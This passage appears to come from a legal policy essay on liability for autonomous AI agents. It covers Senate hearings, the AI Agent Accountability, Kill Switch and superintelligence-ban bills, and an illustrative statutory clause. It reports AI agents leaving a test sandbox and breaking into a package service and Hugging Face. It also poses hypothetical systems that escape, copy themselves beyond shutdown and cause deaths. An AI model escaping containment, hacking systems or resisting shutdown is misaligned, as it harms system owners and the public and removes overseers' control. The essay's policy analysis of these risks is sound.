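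The deadline must start at a definite moment. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the same hearing that agents work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Starting the deadline when a person reads the alert would reward a company for having nobody on watch, while starting it when the monitor raises the alert would force staff to treat many false alarms as real. New York's trigger, which includes knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, is a workable compromise.

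### An enforcer and a sanction

A public enforcer can act when nobody has suffered a loss or the victim won't sue. Federal prosecutors have the widest powers, but an administration friendly to the industry could leave them unused, and a hostile one could use them against a single company. State attorneys general provide some protection against both risks, but make enforcement inconsistent.

Sanctions are harder, because no court can collect more than the company has. In the earlier example, a company with $50 billion in assets had too little at stake to spend $1 billion a year on a precaution that was worth far more to the public. Suppose the law fines the company for omitting the precaution, and inspectors notice the omission one year in four. The expected annual cost of omitting it is a quarter of the fine, so a fine slightly above $4 billion, which the company could pay, makes the precaution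 worth buying. The fine can be much smaller than the harm because inspectors find missing precautions far more often than disasters happen. But this requires a regulator to know which precautions to require.

Courts can also impose sanctions that don't depend on the company's wealth, such as suspending a system or imprisoning executives. Insurance is another possibility. The Price-Anderson Act requires operators of large US nuclear reactors to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident at any of them. The pool raises more than one company could, although the Act caps what the operators owe.

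### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On September 30, 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Josh Hawley, who chaired it, argued that an AI agent is a product and that people who make one recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Most other Republicans on the panel emphasized competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. According to Krishnan, the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

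The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It responds to a question lawyers had been asking since the summer: whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a company whose agent acted without human instruction. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raised the question in August. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill that would give verified agents access to online platforms. Warner introduced it on the day OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

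According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Hawley-Murphy bill has three main parts. It would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. And it would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offense.

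The operator's offense places fault in the decision to run the agent, so the prosecutor no longer needs to prove that a person intended the access. But the phrase "an AI agent that recklessly causes" damage is ambiguous. If the agent must be reckless, a court has to find that software consciously disregarded a risk, and a careful operator in Case B could be guilty because of something it never foresaw. If the operator must be reckless, the offense covers Case C but not Case B. The second reading is better policy, and Hawley's account supports it. In an op-ed before the hearing, he wrote that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Congress could remove the ambiguity by requiring that the operator be reckless about the break-in.

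The developer's offense is broader. All the major developers have reason to know that their models can hack, so guilt would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Hawley's op-ed described a narrower rule, for companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime. Adding "reason to know" would help prosecutors when no single team at a company saw the whole danger. It would also allow a criminal conviction for something close to carelessness, and Murphy said the bill would make heads of AI companies "face prison time".

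The bill would let attorneys general sue without a private victim, but only once someone had committed, attempted or conspired to commit a hacking offense. Attempt requires intent, so they probably couldn't sue a reckless company whose AI agents hadn't yet broken into anything. The reported provisions include no duty to report an incident or preserve evidence, and the state laws discussed earlier would only partly fill that gap.

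The bill is also limited to hacking. If a customer gives an agent access to a bank account and the agent sends money to the wrong place, it has arguably not hacked anything, because the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* distinguished entering off-limits parts of a computer from misusing permitted access. The bill also would not cover an agent that makes a false police report. In Case D, the offense could apply if the system broke into the machines it copied itself to. But a system that paid for its own servers and hired a laboratory to make a pathogen might kill people without doing anything the bill lists.

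### Kill switches and a ban on superintelligence

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. The table compares both bills with the Hawley-Murphy bill.

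| Choice | AI Agent Accountability Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Hacking damage or loss that an agent causes | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment, unintended mass harm or pursuit of an unintended goal, outside structured testing | Developing or deploying a system with prohibited capabilities |
| Who answers | Operators and developers | Companies that offer a costly AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Any person or entity |
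| Fault | Operators: knowingly running the agent, with recklessness; developers: reason to know it can hack, and no reasonable safeguards | None, though culpability affects the penalty | Violating or trying to get around the ban or pause |
| Trigger | A hacking incident | A covered incident, which may hurt nobody | Before any incident |
| Main duties | Reasonable safeguards | Keep the ability to shut down; report within 15 days; preserve weights and records after an order | Pause advanced development until a new agency sets rules |
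| Enforcer | Prosecutors and attorneys general | Secretary of Homeland Security | New cabinet-level agency |
| Maximum sanction | Prison | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

The Kill Switch Act does the most to address the period after an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to shut a system down after determining that a covered incident has occurred, whereas the AEGIS draft would require going to court first. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and can go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. If a company just above the revenue threshold defied an order for 25 days, the daily penalties would add up to its whole qualifying revenue.

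But the bill's definitions would probably have excluded much of the July attack. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test. If California had a similar law, it could reply that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and an internal research model did most of the hacking. In Case D, if a commercial system copies itself beyond its developer's reach, the developer might be in violation from the first day because it can no longer shut the system down. The bill would not cover an unreleased system.

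Sanders and Casar would intervene much earlier, by banning superintelligence. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity" would also count. Crowell & Moring describe the criteria differently, as including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the ban would cover models that companies already sell, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could argue that its model lacked one.

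The ban requires neither a victim nor an incident, so it is the only one of the three that would apply to Case D before the system was built. The sponsors justify it partly by the companies' own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each said they would halt or pause development if safety fell behind. The ban also has the greatest drawback of the three, because a pause would stop careful companies along with reckless ones.

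None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Dickinson Wright described the Hawley-Murphy bill as a proposal on November 9. Crowell & Moring reports that Lieu plans to push his bill in the new Congress, and that Sanders and Casar introduced theirs in both chambers in September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on September 3 that support for the ban was unclear. All three bills will lapse in early January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report, which is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so the two bills with Republican sponsors have a better chance than the ban.

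Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, may move first. Rep. Lori Trahan is reworking it to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws that are less strict, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The version introduced in June would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover unreleased systems, unlike the power in the Kill Switch Act.

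### An illustrative clause

The clause below is illustrative and comes from no bill. It combines the options above that seem to cost least.

Under the statute, an incident would occur when an automated system, by steps that no person directed, enters a computer or account without its owner's permission, kills or seriously injures someone, or runs where neither its developer nor its operator can promptly stop it. The responsible parties would be the company that trained the system and any business that knowingly runs it or a copy of it. A responsible party would commit an offense if it started, continued or released a system in conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of an incident, and an incident followed. The prosecutor would not need to prove loss or injury. A responsible party that failed to take reasonable precautions against an incident would owe a civil penalty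 whether or not an incident followed, but following a standard published by the designated agency would be a defense to that penalty. A responsible party that learned of an incident, or had good reason to believe that one had occurred, would have to take all reasonable steps at once to stop the system, warn those it might harm, and preserve its weights and logs. It would also have to report to the agency within 72 hours. Knowingly failing to meet these duties would be a second offense. Prosecutors could not use a report made on time to prove the first offense, but they could use evidence obtained independently of the report. The Attorney General or a state attorney general could enforce the statute without showing that anyone suffered a loss, and a court could suspend the system and impose a fine of up to 10 percent of annual worldwide revenue.

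In Case A the clause does nothing, because the fraudster directed the cloned voice and wire fraud already covers him.

The break-in in Case B is an incident but not an offense, because nobody at the company consciously disregarded the risk. The company would owe a penalty only if its precautions were unreasonable, but it must stop the agent and tell the computer's owner either way. The owner might then obtain evidence for a negligence suit. But the clause does not compensate the owner, who would still need a rule like the CLAIM Act's to recover anything if the company was careful.

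In Case C, the warning establishes recklessness, and paragraph 3 links that recklessness to the incident. The company can still argue that it responded sensibly. On facts like OpenAI's, the two sides would dispute whether the protections that staff added before resuming the tests were enough. The reporting duty would also have applied before the attack. OpenAI's responders discovered the takeover of the package service on July 4 or 5, so a report would have been due by July 8 at the latest, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An agency would have had to react very quickly for the report to help.

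The escape in Case D counts as an incident from the first day, months before anyone dies. If staff saw the danger and ignored it, the offense is complete at once, and prosecutors can add manslaughter when the deaths occur. If the escape surprised a careful developer, there is no offense or penalty, but the developer must warn people and hand over what it knows. The clause fails if the developer never notices the escape. Paragraph 4 then has to cover the case, since reasonable precautions would include a way to detect that a system has escaped.

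### Objections

Leonard Bailey was doubtful about amending the hacking law because he thought such laws should not single out a technology. The clause avoids this by referring to automated systems rather than AI. As a result, paragraph 1(b) would also cover a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and an infusion pump that gives a fatal dose, both of which already have their own regulators. Congress could exempt products under an existing federal safety regime, but this would make the text longer and lead to some argument about which products are exempt.

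**Vagueness.** Due process requires that people be able to tell what a criminal law forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its danger. The Court also indicated that laws applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did were generally valid. Paragraph 3 applies that kind of standard. A criminal offense that depends on what an imaginary human would have been guilty of might be more open to a vagueness challenge. "Reasonable precautions" in paragraph 4 is vaguer, which is a reason to limit that paragraph to civil liability and let companies rely on a published standard. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards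 and Technology write standards for the secure use of agents, and companies could rely on those.

**Weaker incentives to disclose.** The best evidence against OpenAI is its own technical report, and a company that expects prosecution may write less. Aviation has a partial solution. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize pilots for unintentional violations that they promptly report to a confidential system run by NASA, although the protection excludes accidents and crimes. Paragraph 7 borrows this idea, and the Kill Switch Act would make voluntary disclosure a factor in setting penalties. Neither removes the problem, because investigators can still use a report to decide where to look. The separate offense for silence should also encourage disclosure where someone might find out anyway, but discovery is less likely when only the developer can detect an escape.

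**Open-weight developers.** Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them, and they can't switch off the copies. Under paragraph 2, businesses that run the copies are responsible for them. But paragraph 3 also covers releasing a system, and with enough copies, at least one is nearly certain to cause harm. If each of a million copies had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a break-in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in would be over 99.99 percent. The publisher would then depend on persuading a jury that the risk was justified. A legislature could limit liability for publication to risks of death or serious injury. The Kill Switch Act delegates the matter to the Secretary, who must consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions each year. The Act also exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or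 non-commercial use.

**Competition with China.** At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China", and Rick Scott made a similar point. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, had already argued that two earlier Hawley bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. The objection is strong against the Sanders-Casar pause, because American law can't bind Chinese laboratories and the international agreements the bill seeks may take years. It is weaker against a duty to contain and report, because losing control of agents also hurts developers. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI's defense in the LASST suit is that it slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Still, the duty would not stop Chinese developers from running riskier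 tests sooner if they face no similar duty.

Existing liability law helps settle whose act it was when an AI agent causes harm, but a plaintiff or prosecutor must still prove carelessness or intent. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) finds that accountability generally runs to the people and companies behind an agent. Dickinson Wright adds that the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't say that its software acted on its own. Even Paul Ohm, who praised the "flexible and adaptable" common law at the hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. His proposal would do more for the victim in Case B than the clause would, but a right to compensation would not by itself require a developer in Case D to warn strangers that its escaped system might be running on their machines.
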